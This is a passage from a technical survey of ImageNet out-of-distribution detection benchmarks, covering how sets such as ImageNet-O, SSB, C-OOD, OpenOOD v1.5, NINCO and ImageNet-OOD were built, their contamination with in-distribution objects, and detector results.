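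| C-OOD | 11 groups of 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes for each model | the tested model's own confidence |

### Plants, scenery and textures

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) put together the first four sets, which became popular for testing ImageNet models. They looked for plants and scenes whose names don't overlap with ImageNet-1K's classes, and used all of Textures.

Their own detector, also called MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and adds an "others" category to each. A photograph of a dog should get a low "others" probability in the animal group and a high one in the other seven, while an outlier should get a high one in all eight. The anomaly score is therefore the lowest of the eight probabilities. The table gives AUROCs. The energy score is $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, a smoothed version of MaxLogit, and KL matching is the template method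 that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed alongside MaxLogit.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.6% | 78.3% | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Energy | 88.5% | 85.3% | 81.4% | 75.8% |
| KL matching | 93.0% | 78.7% | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.3% | 65.2% | 64.5% | 72.1% |
| MOS | 98.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 81.2% |

The SUN and Places columns are close because the two sets cover mostly the same kinds of scenes, with 38 of the 50 Places scenes appearing under the same name in the SUN list. An average over the four sets therefore counts outdoor scenery twice. KL matching leads the energy score by 1.1 points on the usual average, but by 3.4 points if SUN and Places count as one set.

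These outliers also differ from most of ImageNet-1K, which consists largely of animals and manufactured objects. A detector can probably do well on scenery and textures just by flagging pictures with no central object.

Choosing outlier classes by name can also let in images that show ImageNet-1K classes. For example, a photograph labelled "corn field" shows corn, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *ViM* that many of the SUN and Places images are indistinguishable from normal ones, and that the "bubbly" texture overlaps with the class "bubble". Bitterwolf and colleagues later measured how common such images are.

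### ImageNet-O and the network that chose it

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected outliers chosen to look like ImageNet photographs and be hard to detect. They started from ImageNet-22K, removed the ImageNet-1K classes, and kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the ImageNet-1K class "triceratops".

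The original test uses only 200 ImageNet-1K classes as normal, with 50 validation images each. It combines these 10,000 normal images with 2,000 outliers, so a random detector has an AUPR-Out of 16.7%. With MSP, a ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than chance.

That result is partly circular, because a ResNet-50's confidence decided which images went into the set. Suppose two models, A and B, give every normal image a confidence of 0.6 and give six candidate outliers these values:

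| Outlier | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On all six outliers, each model ranks four correctly, for an AUROC of 67%. If a researcher keeps only the two outliers that A ranks incorrectly, A's AUROC falls to 0% and B's to 50%. B looks much better, although the two models are equally good. Keeping only the two that B ranks incorrectly would reverse the order.

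The best defence of ImageNet-O is that the mistakes carry over to networks that weren't used to choose its images. Hendrycks and colleagues found AUPRs of 16.1% for a DenseNet-121, 18.0% for a ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer. The networks evidently share many weaknesses, but not all of them. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports results for 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O. The ResNet-50 came last, and many of the others did quite well.

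The selection may also favour some scores over others. Wang and colleagues found that scores based on features, such as Mahalanobis, do well on ImageNet-O, while every score they tried based on logits or probabilities does worse. They conclude that logits discard useful information. However, the images were chosen because their softmax probabilities were misleading, which would produce the same pattern. Textures supports the conclusion better, because feature-based scores also led there and its images were not chosen using a model.

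### OpenImage-O, checked image by image

To avoid both problems, Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O. They selected its 17,632 outliers one image at a time from the test set of OpenImage-V3, a collection of 125,436 photographs taken from Flickr without a fixed list of subjects. OpenImage-O is therefore much more varied than a collection of plants or textures.

They argue that a set with a narrow theme is easy to "hack", because a method can score well if it happens to suit that theme. As evidence, they compared nine detectors on the same network and measured how far the best one scored above the average. The gap was 10.5 points on Textures, 6.1 on iNaturalist and 5.6 on OpenImage-O. This is only suggestive, since a large gap could also mean that one method really is better.

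Their own score, ViM, combines features with logits. They find the directions in which the features of normal training images vary most, and measure the length $r(x)$ of the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside those directions. The anomaly score is equivalent to

$$\alpha\, r(x)-\log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

where $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. An image looks anomalous if its features are unusual or its logits are low. With a BiT network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% on OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, Textures and iNaturalist, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method.

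### Distance in the class tree

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control how different the outliers are in meaning. It takes outlier classes from ImageNet-21K-P and ranks them by distance in the class hierarchy. The distance $d(u,c)$ is the number of steps along the tree between classes $u$ and $c$.

Take "cow" as a candidate outlier and "African elephant" as an ID class. In the simplified tree used for ImageNet-21K-P, the path is cow, placental, elephant, African elephant, so the distance is 3. The path from "cow" to another ID class, "black swan", is longer: cow, placental, mammal, vertebrate, bird, aquatic bird, swan, black swan. That makes 7 steps. (WordNet itself has more levels, so both distances would be larger there.) Vaze and colleagues add up the distances to all 1,000 ID classes:

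$$D(u)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{ImageNet-1K}} d(u,c)$$

The two classes above contribute 10 to the total for "cow". Sorting by $D$ gives 1,000 "Hard" classes with small totals and 1,000 "Easy" classes with large totals. Each class has 50 images.

The sum measures closeness to ImageNet-1K as a whole, so it can miss closeness to a single class. A candidate 2 steps from one ID class and 12 from the other 999 has a total of 11,990. A candidate 8 steps from all of them has a total of 8,000 and counts as harder, although the first is probably easier to confuse with something normal. Vaze and colleagues instead used similarity to individual training classes for their companion tests on birds, cars and aircraft, based on labelled features such as the shape of a bird's bill.

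Choosing classes a short distance away also brings in some that are not really outliers. "Elephant" is one step from "African elephant", closer than any sibling, but it is not a clean outlier because many pictures of elephants show African ones.

With a ResNet-50, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy classes and 72.8% on the Hard ones. ARPL, a more complex method that learns a point representing "not this class" for each class, scored 79.3% and 74.0%. The choice of outlier classes mattered far more than their number, since increasing the number of random classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

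### Do better classifiers detect better?

Vaze and colleagues also found that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. They could have been worse at it, if their accuracy came from fitting the known classes too closely. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on small datasets. On ImageNet, it was 0.88 for the Hard classes and 0.63 for the Easy ones across a range of networks, and at least 0.99 among ResNets alone.

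They then improved the MSP baseline just by training the classifier for more epochs, with stronger image alterations and softened labels. On a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, the baseline's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, compared with 79.3% for the best published method. Some of the apparent progress in detection had therefore probably come from better-trained classifiers.

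Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, and that a calibrated classifier should be unsure about things it doesn't know. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The second claim is weak because calibration only describes images of known classes. It doesn't guarantee anything about the classifier's confidence on a new class.

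Larger comparisons suggest that the link between accuracy and outlier detection is real but weaker among strong models. Galil and colleagues compared 525 classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average AUROC. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty of the outliers. For these models, AUROC correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77) with how well a model's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones on normal images.

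In Vaze and colleagues' study, a vision transformer detected new classes better than expected from its accuracy, but its pretraining data included some of those classes.

### A separate test for every model

Galil and colleagues deal with the bias in ImageNet-O by letting each model determine its own hard cases. Their framework is called C-OOD, for "class-out-of-distribution". It starts with ImageNet-21K and removes more than the ImageNet-1K classes. It also drops every ancestor and descendant of an ID class, duplicates such as a second "hen" class, and pairs that usually appear together, such as "pool table" and the ID class "pool ball". The remaining steps are:

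1. Take 200 images of each remaining class, 150 for measuring difficulty and 50 for the test.
2. Average the model's confidence over the 150 images. A high average means that the class is hard for this model to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form every possible group of 1,000 neighbours in the ranking.
4. Keep 11 groups at equal intervals, from severity 0 (easiest) to severity 10 (hardest).

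Detection gets worse for every model as severity rises, and is close to chance at severity 10. Across the models, most classes appear at every severity level, so a class's difficulty depends heavily on the model. An exception is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet-1K class. All 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

Averaging over the severity levels would hide differences between them. The best version of CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet-1K's labels, had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models, but fell below the median at severity 10. Galil and colleagues suggest that class names may be the cause, since CLIP matches images to text and names such as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word. They also conclude that the ranking of models stays similar across levels. This is true of neighbouring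 levels, but the correlation between the rankings at severity 0 and severity 10 is only 0.38.

Comparing models is less simple when each one takes a different test. Galil and colleagues offer an argument for severity 10. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest group, $Z$, than model B does on its hardest group, $K$. Since $Z$ is the hardest group for A, A must do at least as well on $K$:

$$\text{AUROC}(A,K)\ge\text{AUROC}(A,Z)>\text{AUROC}(B,K)$$

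A therefore beats B on the same images if the first inequality holds. It doesn't always hold, because the framework defines "hardest" by average confidence, while AUROC depends on rank. For example, if every normal image scores 0.6, a group with confidences of 1.0 and 0.5 has a higher average (0.75) than a group with 0.7 and 0.7, but its AUROC is 50% and the second group's is 0%. With 1,000 classes per group, such reversals are probably small, but a narrow lead at severity 10 doesn't prove that one model is better. The argument also doesn't cover the middle severity levels.

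### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

By the early 2020s, nearly every paper used a different mix of these sets. *OpenOOD* (2022) offered a common mix and divided the outliers into "near" and "far". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) revised it and extended its ImageNet tests. The ImageNet-1K test in v1.5 uses 45,000 validation images as normal. The near group contains SSB-hard, a 980-class version of Vaze and colleagues' Hard classes, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

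For CIFAR-10, "near" outliers are those with similar content. Zhang and colleagues found this criterion too ambiguous with 1,000 classes, so they grouped the ImageNet outlier sets by how well detectors scored on them. Near outliers on ImageNet are therefore harder to detect by definition, and their difficulty isn't evidence that similar content makes detection hard.

The table shows some of their AUROCs with a ResNet-50. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, but leaves the image unchanged.

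| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% |

Of the 26 methods with results on ImageNet-1K, MSP ranks 20th on the far group but 9th on the near group. The best method beats it by 10.5 points on far outliers and only 2.2 on near ones. Much of the progress since 2016 has therefore been on plants, textures and other unrelated pictures. ViM, for example, scores 7.5 points higher than MSP on far outliers but 3.9 points lower on near ones.

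MOS had beaten MSP by almost 11 points on Huang and Li's own four sets, but here it trails on both groups. This test uses a different network and leaves out SUN and Places, where MOS had its largest leads.

Rankings also depend on the network. ASH and ReAct do much worse on vision transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score improves. The transformers in this test classify about 81% of normal images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but show no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most scores were designed for networks like ResNet.

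The highest near AUROC, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image. AugMix raised ASH's near AUROC by 4.0 points but MSP's by only 1.5.

### Blurred photographs and drawings as normal images

A user may also want a detector to accept a blurred or painted dog as a dog. OpenOOD v1.5's "full-spectrum" test therefore adds covariate-shifted images to the normal set and keeps the same outliers. The added images come from ImageNet-C (photographs with artificial damage such as blur), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected in the same way as the originals).

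On near outliers, most methods lose more than 10 points. MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, which understates the problem because almost half of the normal images are still the ordinary ones. There are 50,000 shifted images, and AUROC averages over all normal images, so the AUROC $a$ for the shifted ones alone follows from

$$\frac{45{,}000\times 76.0+50{,}000\times a}{95{,}000}=60.8$$

which gives about 47%. MSP thus treats a drawing or damaged photograph of a known object as slightly more anomalous than an object of an unknown class. MOS dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%, which corresponds to about 60% on the shifted images.

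Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, because people would not call a blurred dog unknown, and a system that rejects such images loses the chance to classify them correctly. By the same calculation, however, the ResNet-50 labels only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. Flagging the rest may be useful if the aim is to avoid wrong answers, but it is a mistake if the aim is to find new classes.

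### Which sets still leave room for improvement

iNaturalist is saturated. MOS reached 98.2% in 2021, and label errors probably leave little room above that. If 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images show no ImageNet-1K object, as Volkov and colleagues estimate, a detector that can't tell those from the outliers but ranks everything else perfectly would score about 98.1%. The far group as a whole is nearly saturated, at 96.1% for ASH with AugMix.

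The near group and C-OOD's highest severity level still leave room for improvement. The best score on the near group in OpenOOD v1.5 is 82.2%. ImageNet-O is still hard for many models trained only on ImageNet-1K, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it becomes trivial for models trained on ImageNet-22K.

Newer results are hard to place on the same scale because they often use a different model. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test mainly with CLIP, using NINCO, ImageNet-O and a set called ImageNet-OOD as outliers, without any of Huang and Li's four. They report that their score, LogitGap, beats earlier ones such as MSP and MaxLogit. It is the average gap between the largest logit and the next $N-1$:

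$$s_{\text{gap}}(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\big(z'_1-z'_j\big)$$

where $z'_1\ge z'_2\ge\dots$ are the sorted logits. If $N$ includes all the classes, this gives the same ranking as ODIN with a large $T$ and no change to the image, since both then depend on how far the largest logit exceeds the average. The new part is leaving out the lowest logits, which Liang and colleagues found to be mostly noise.

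Lee and Kang measured 89.1% in 2026 without training on outliers, which is between the best near-outlier and far-outlier results in OpenOOD v1.5. Their figure is an average over different networks and outlier sets, so it can't show whether near outliers have become easier to detect.

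## NINCO: how many supposed outliers show ImageNet-1K objects

An outlier set for ImageNet-1K is only useful if its images really are outliers. Most builders of these sets checked class names or WordNet distances, and few looked at every image. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples of the images and found that more than half of those from three of the sets showed an object from one of the thousand classes. They then built a set without such objects and called it NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects".

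### The audit

The NINCO paper checked about 400 random images from each outlier set for ImageNet-1K objects, including partly hidden ones and ones in the background. The percentages exclude images judged unclear.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
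| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

ImageNet-1K-OOD contains 50,000 images from 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes. 360OpenSetClasses uses the 360 classes that were in the 2010 ImageNet challenge but not in the 2012 one.

The two cleanest sets are OpenImage-O, which people checked image by image, and the iNaturalist plants, which cover a narrow subject with few ImageNet-1K classes.

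With samples of this size, the figure for Places is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Unclear images add to the uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues put them at no more than 6.7% of any sample, but the clean images they released imply a higher share for some sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* lists 151 clean images for SSB-easy. If 53.4% of the clear images show an ImageNet-1K object, there are 173 such images, and the remaining 76 of the 400 were unclear. The true share for SSB-easy could then be from 43% to 62%, depending on what the unclear images show.

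### Categorical and incidental contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ID contamination. One is categorical contamination, where the whole source class overlaps with an ImageNet-1K class. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1K has "hay". The "underwater" pictures in Places mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet-1K classes. In ImageNet-O, pictures of pickles overlap with "cucumber".

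In incidental contamination, the source class is a genuine outlier but a photograph from it also shows an ID object. A picture of the sky may include an aeroplane, and a table knife often lies next to a plate. Sometimes the same object fits both classes, as when a "striped" texture image shows a zebra. Removing whole classes therefore leaves some contaminated images behind. Wang and colleagues dropped four texture classes that overlapped with ImageNet-1K, such as "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still showed an ID object.

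Filtering with WordNet doesn't remove all the categorical cases either. Galil and colleagues removed every ancestor and descendant of an ImageNet-1K class from C-OOD, yet 38.2% of the sampled images were contaminated. A photograph of an orange tree may well show the fruit, but the two are in different branches of WordNet because the tree is not a kind of orange. Most pictures of "police dog" show German shepherds, but the category is neither a parent nor a child of any breed in WordNet. "Alley cat" has the same problem with the cat classes.

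Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and difficult outlier set requires checking the images by hand, because a program that could find every ID object in difficult images would already have solved the problem the benchmark is meant to pose. A classifier can still suggest what to look for, and they used one this way.

### What contamination does to FPR95

FPR95 counts every accepted image from the outlier set as a mistake. Let $p$ be the share of the test set that shows ID objects, $a$ the rate at which the detector accepts those images, and $f$ the rate at which it accepts true outliers. Then

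$$\text{measured FPR95}=(1-p)f+pa$$

Only $f$ measures the detector's mistakes. A perfect detector has $f=0$ and should accept contaminated images about as often as other ID images, so $a=0.95$. On Places, where $p=0.595$, its measured FPR95 would be $0.595\times0.95\approx57\%$. A reader who didn't know about the contamination would think the detector had missed more than half of the outliers.

The table gives the FPR95 of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K before and after removing the contaminated and unclear images from the samples.

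| Score | Places, all | Places, clean | Species, all | Species, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Mahalanobis leads MSP by 1.2 points on the full Places sample and by 7.9 points on the clean one.

The formula also gives the acceptance rate for the contaminated images. For Mahalanobis on Species,

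$$49.5=0.43\times16.3+0.57\,a\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx75\%$$

The same calculation gives 85% for MSP. Both are below 95%, probably because many of the ID objects are small, partly hidden or in the background, while ImageNet photographs usually show their objects prominently. A detector that misses such an object rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as a success. Mahalanobis therefore has a better measured score on Species (49.5%) than a perfect detector would (54%), even though it accepts 16.3% of the true outliers.

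In 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 detection methods on the full sets and on the clean samples. The table gives the lowest FPR95 in each case and the score a perfect detector would get on the full set.

| Test set | Perfect detector, full set | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
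| SSB-easy | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| C-OOD | 36.3% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 30.5% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% |

EVA02-L appears to beat a perfect detector on five of these seven sets. Judging by its score on Places, it accepted at most about 36% of the contaminated images there. This may be partly because choosing the method with the lowest measured FPR95 favours methods that reject familiar objects. A lower FPR95 on a heavily contaminated set is therefore not always better.

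The two SSB sets are supposed to differ in difficulty. EVA02-L's scores on them are only 3.1 points apart when all images are included, but 16.7 points apart on the clean images. The Easy set is more contaminated, which hid most of the difference.

Contamination also lowers AUROC. If contaminated images rank like random ID images, a perfect detector's AUROC is $1-p/2$, or about 79% on SSB-hard. The "near" group in OpenOOD v1.5 pairs SSB-hard with NINCO. If the two sets count equally, a perfect detector would average about 90% on the group, so the best score in that study, 82.2%, is closer to perfect than it looks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, EVA02-L reached 92.7% on the full SSB-hard, well above a perfect detector's 79%, so EVA02-L evidently scored many contaminated images as less familiar than ordinary ID images.

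### How a better model can score worse

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ViT and a weaker ResNet-50. Both models accept 95% of ID images at an MSP threshold of 38%. One test photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The ViT recognises the pole, an ImageNet-1K class, with enough confidence to accept the image. The ResNet-50 recognises nothing and rejects the image. The benchmark counts the ViT's acceptance as an error and the ResNet-50's rejection as correct.

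Another photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognises the oranges and accepts the image. The ResNet-50 wrongly labels the picture "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is so low that it gets credit for rejecting an outlier.

Such cases can reverse a ranking. Suppose an older model accepts 40% of true outliers and 60% of contaminated images, while a newer one accepts 20% and 90%. On a set as contaminated as Places, their measured scores are

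$$0.405\times40+0.595\times60\approx52\%,\qquad 0.405\times20+0.595\times90\approx62\%$$

The newer model makes half as many real mistakes but scores 10 points worse.

For some applications, such as a wildlife survey, it is reasonable to want a detector to flag the flying fox photograph whatever is in the background, because the animal is the main subject. By that standard, the ResNet-50's rejection is correct. But the labels in the old sets don't settle whether that standard is right, and they can't help with a hayfield picture, where the main subject is itself an ImageNet-1K class. Leaving both kinds of picture out of the test avoids the dispute.

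### Building a clean set

NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from several other datasets and websites. Only one class, "bagpipe", comes from ImageNet-21K. Most classes have close to 100 images, but the smallest has 31 and the largest has 176.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked that each class as a whole was outside ImageNet-1K, using WordNet definitions, dictionaries, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. They ruled out a class if it matched any one of the synonyms in an ImageNet-1K class's name, even if it didn't match the others. For instance, they judged that northern elephant seals don't count as "sea lion", partly because they lack the visible ears that sea lions have.

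They then inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's five most likely labels displayed next to it to help them remember the thousand classes. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible, or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images that didn't show the outlier itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

Because the ViT suggested labels, the person checking an image may have been more likely to overlook an object that the ViT had missed. Any ID objects left in NINCO could therefore be ones that this kind of model tends to miss, which would slightly favour such models in the results.

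Bitterwolf and colleagues compute FPR95 for each class and average the 64 values, so a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. They also recommend publishing per-class results. In addition to NINCO, they released the 2,715 clean images from the audit.

### Which detectors work on NINCO

They tested 26 classifiers with 11 detection methods. The table gives the mean FPR95 for some of them. "21K" marks models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network.

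| Method | ViT, 21K | ViT, ImageNet-1K only | ConvNeXt, 21K | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 69.5% | 47.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| MaxLogit | 37.8% | 67.7% | 41.1% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 69.4% | 41.5% | 65.4% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 65.8% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 57.1% | 42.4% | 60.6% | 69.5% |

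The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis score is the best combination, but the same score makes a ResNet-50 worse than plain MSP. Relative Mahalanobis is more dependable. It takes the squared distance $d_c(x)$ to each class average and subtracts the distance $d_0(x)$ to the average of all training images, which it measures with a covariance matrix that ignores the class labels:

$$\text{anomaly score}=\min_c d_c(x)-d_0(x)$$

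The subtraction discounts ways an image is unusual relative to the whole training set. Only this score and two based on the angle between feature vectors improved on MSP fairly consistently.

FPR95 varies widely between classes, which the means don't show. With the best combination, it is above 50% on 17 classes and below 10% on at least 27. It is 91% on the cat-faced spider, which the model confuses with the ImageNet-1K class "barn spider", and 84% on doughnuts, which the model confuses with bagels. MaxLogit's gain over MSP on the ViT comes mainly from the easier classes, and the two scores are about equally poor on the hard ones.

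Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made classifiers more accurate, which tends to improve MSP, and also seems to have produced better features for detection. The clearest example is BiT, which is only 82.3% accurate but reached 40.7% with ViM. The best result for any model trained on ImageNet-1K alone was 53.7%, from a network with 84.9% accuracy.

Other kinds of pretraining helped less. Two ViTs pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K were slightly more accurate than the ViT in the table, at 86.2% and 86.6%, but their best scores were 53.7% and 49.1%. Many of NINCO's classes have a close match in ImageNet-21K, so having seen similar classes in pretraining could explain some of the difference. But Bitterwolf and colleagues compared classes with and without a match and found no substantial change in the pattern.

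Methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For the ViT in the table, ViM was the best method on the older sets, but Mahalanobis is the best on NINCO. Contamination explains only part of this change, because the two methods tie at 22.4% on the clean images from the older sets. The choice of outlier classes evidently matters too.

### Black squares and coloured stripes

NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images that any good detector should reject. Some images are a single colour, such as black, white or a random shade. Others show coloured stripes, random noise, blurred noise, or the shuffled pixels of an ImageNet photograph. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

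Several methods that do well on photographs fail here. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and Mahalanobis accept every black, white and grey image. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each fail more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. These failures could matter in practice, since a broken or covered camera may produce a single-colour image.

The pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis passes all 17 tests, so a detector can do well on both the tests and NINCO. However, the larger of two CLIP models, used without further training and with an MSP-like score, also passes every test but has a mean FPR95 of 67.1% on NINCO.

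The number of failed tests is a rough measure. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so that test in effect checks a single image, and the result is nearly always 0% or 100%. Black, white and grey images also resemble each other, so one weakness can produce several failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues sensibly keep these results out of the NINCO average.

### What a hand-made set leaves out

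Nobody can draw a random sample of everything ImageNet-1K lacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their classes to be varied and difficult, so the mean FPR95 is specific to those classes and doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in use. Thirty-seven of the 64 classes are organisms, so someone who needs to detect unfamiliar machines would learn more from the results on individual classes than from the mean.

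In ordinary photographs, an unfamiliar thing often appears next to familiar ones, like the flying fox with its oranges. The strict rule also excludes these pictures from NINCO, so a detector could do well on the benchmark and still fail whenever a known object is in view.

Only the people who wrote the rule applied it. They argue that this made their decisions more consistent than those of hired workers, which is plausible because they could research each difficult class in depth. But they report no independent check, so there is no estimate of how many ID objects they missed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* raises a separate concern that a detector might exploit differences in appearance, because NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet's own collection process.

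### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were also using NINCO to test models that match images to text. In experiments with CLIP, Liang and colleagues tested detectors without training and detectors trained on one or four labelled images per class.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports the best results from 2026. Each row of the table shows one model's results with the best of 21 detection methods, chosen separately for each of the two metrics.

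| Model | FPR95 on NINCO | AUROC on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 96.6% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 96.0% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 24.2% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 86.5% |

EVA02-L reached its scores with Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method that scales all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distances. The model still accepts about 990 of the 5,879 outliers.

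Most of the progress since 2023 seems to come from better models. The best AUROC for the pretrained ViT rose only from 95.0% in 2023 to 95.6% in 2026, despite the newer detection methods. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one averages over classes and the later one over images. The 2026 test also excludes some mislabelled images from the normal set. Choosing the best of 21 methods on the test itself also slightly inflates the newer scores.

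Models that match images to text do much worse without training on ImageNet-1K. Across eight of them, the mean FPR95 was 60.9% with an MSP-like score. Adding a long list of names for things outside ImageNet-1K, so that images could match them instead, lowered it to 40.7%. When the list consisted of NINCO's own class names, it fell to 5.3%. The models can evidently distinguish most of these objects from ImageNet-1K's classes when given the right names, but a user wouldn't normally know those names in advance.

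## ImageNet-OOD: separating new classes from changes in appearance

Because NINCO's photographs come from outside ImageNet, a detector might do well on them just by noticing differences in framing, lighting or resolution. Suppose some visual quirk appears in a share $q$ of the outliers and in no ID image. A detector that flags the quirk and ranks everything else at random has

$$\text{AUROC}=q\cdot1+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1+q}{2}$$

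If 40% of the outliers have the quirk, this detector scores 70% while knowing nothing about classes.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove most of this confound. They took its outliers from ImageNet-21K because the ImageNet team collected those images in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They then used the dataset to test whether newer detectors respond to new classes or to changes in appearance.

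### From 11,221 classes to 637

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K-P, which has 11,221 classes. They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors (hypernyms) and descendants (hyponyms). For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it is an ancestor of "ice cream". The same rule excludes "pastry dough", an ImageNet-O class, because it is a kind of "dough".

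Next they removed everything that WordNet lists under "organism", which left 5,074 classes. WordNet sorts living things both by biology and by everyday categories, and it misses many links between the two. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't record it as an ancestor of cattle.

Comparing each of those with all 1,000 ID classes by hand would have meant checking over five million pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore kept only siblings, meaning classes that share a direct parent with an ID class. The siblings of "microwave" include "food processor" and "hot plate". That left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare. From the candidates they picked 1,000 classes that people can tell apart from their ID siblings. "Viola" fails this check because it looks almost the same as "violin" unless the two are side by side.

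Yang and colleagues next applied the common-ancestor rule. A classifier that knows only "dog" and "vehicle" may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as an unusual animal and not as something new. To avoid such cases, they moved each ImageNet-1K class up the tree until it was one level below an ancestor it shares with another ImageNet-1K class. In the example, "dog" becomes "animal", so the rule removes "cat". The rule kept "food processor", presumably because ImageNet-1K has other kitchen appliances, such as the toaster, so "microwave" could not be broadened.

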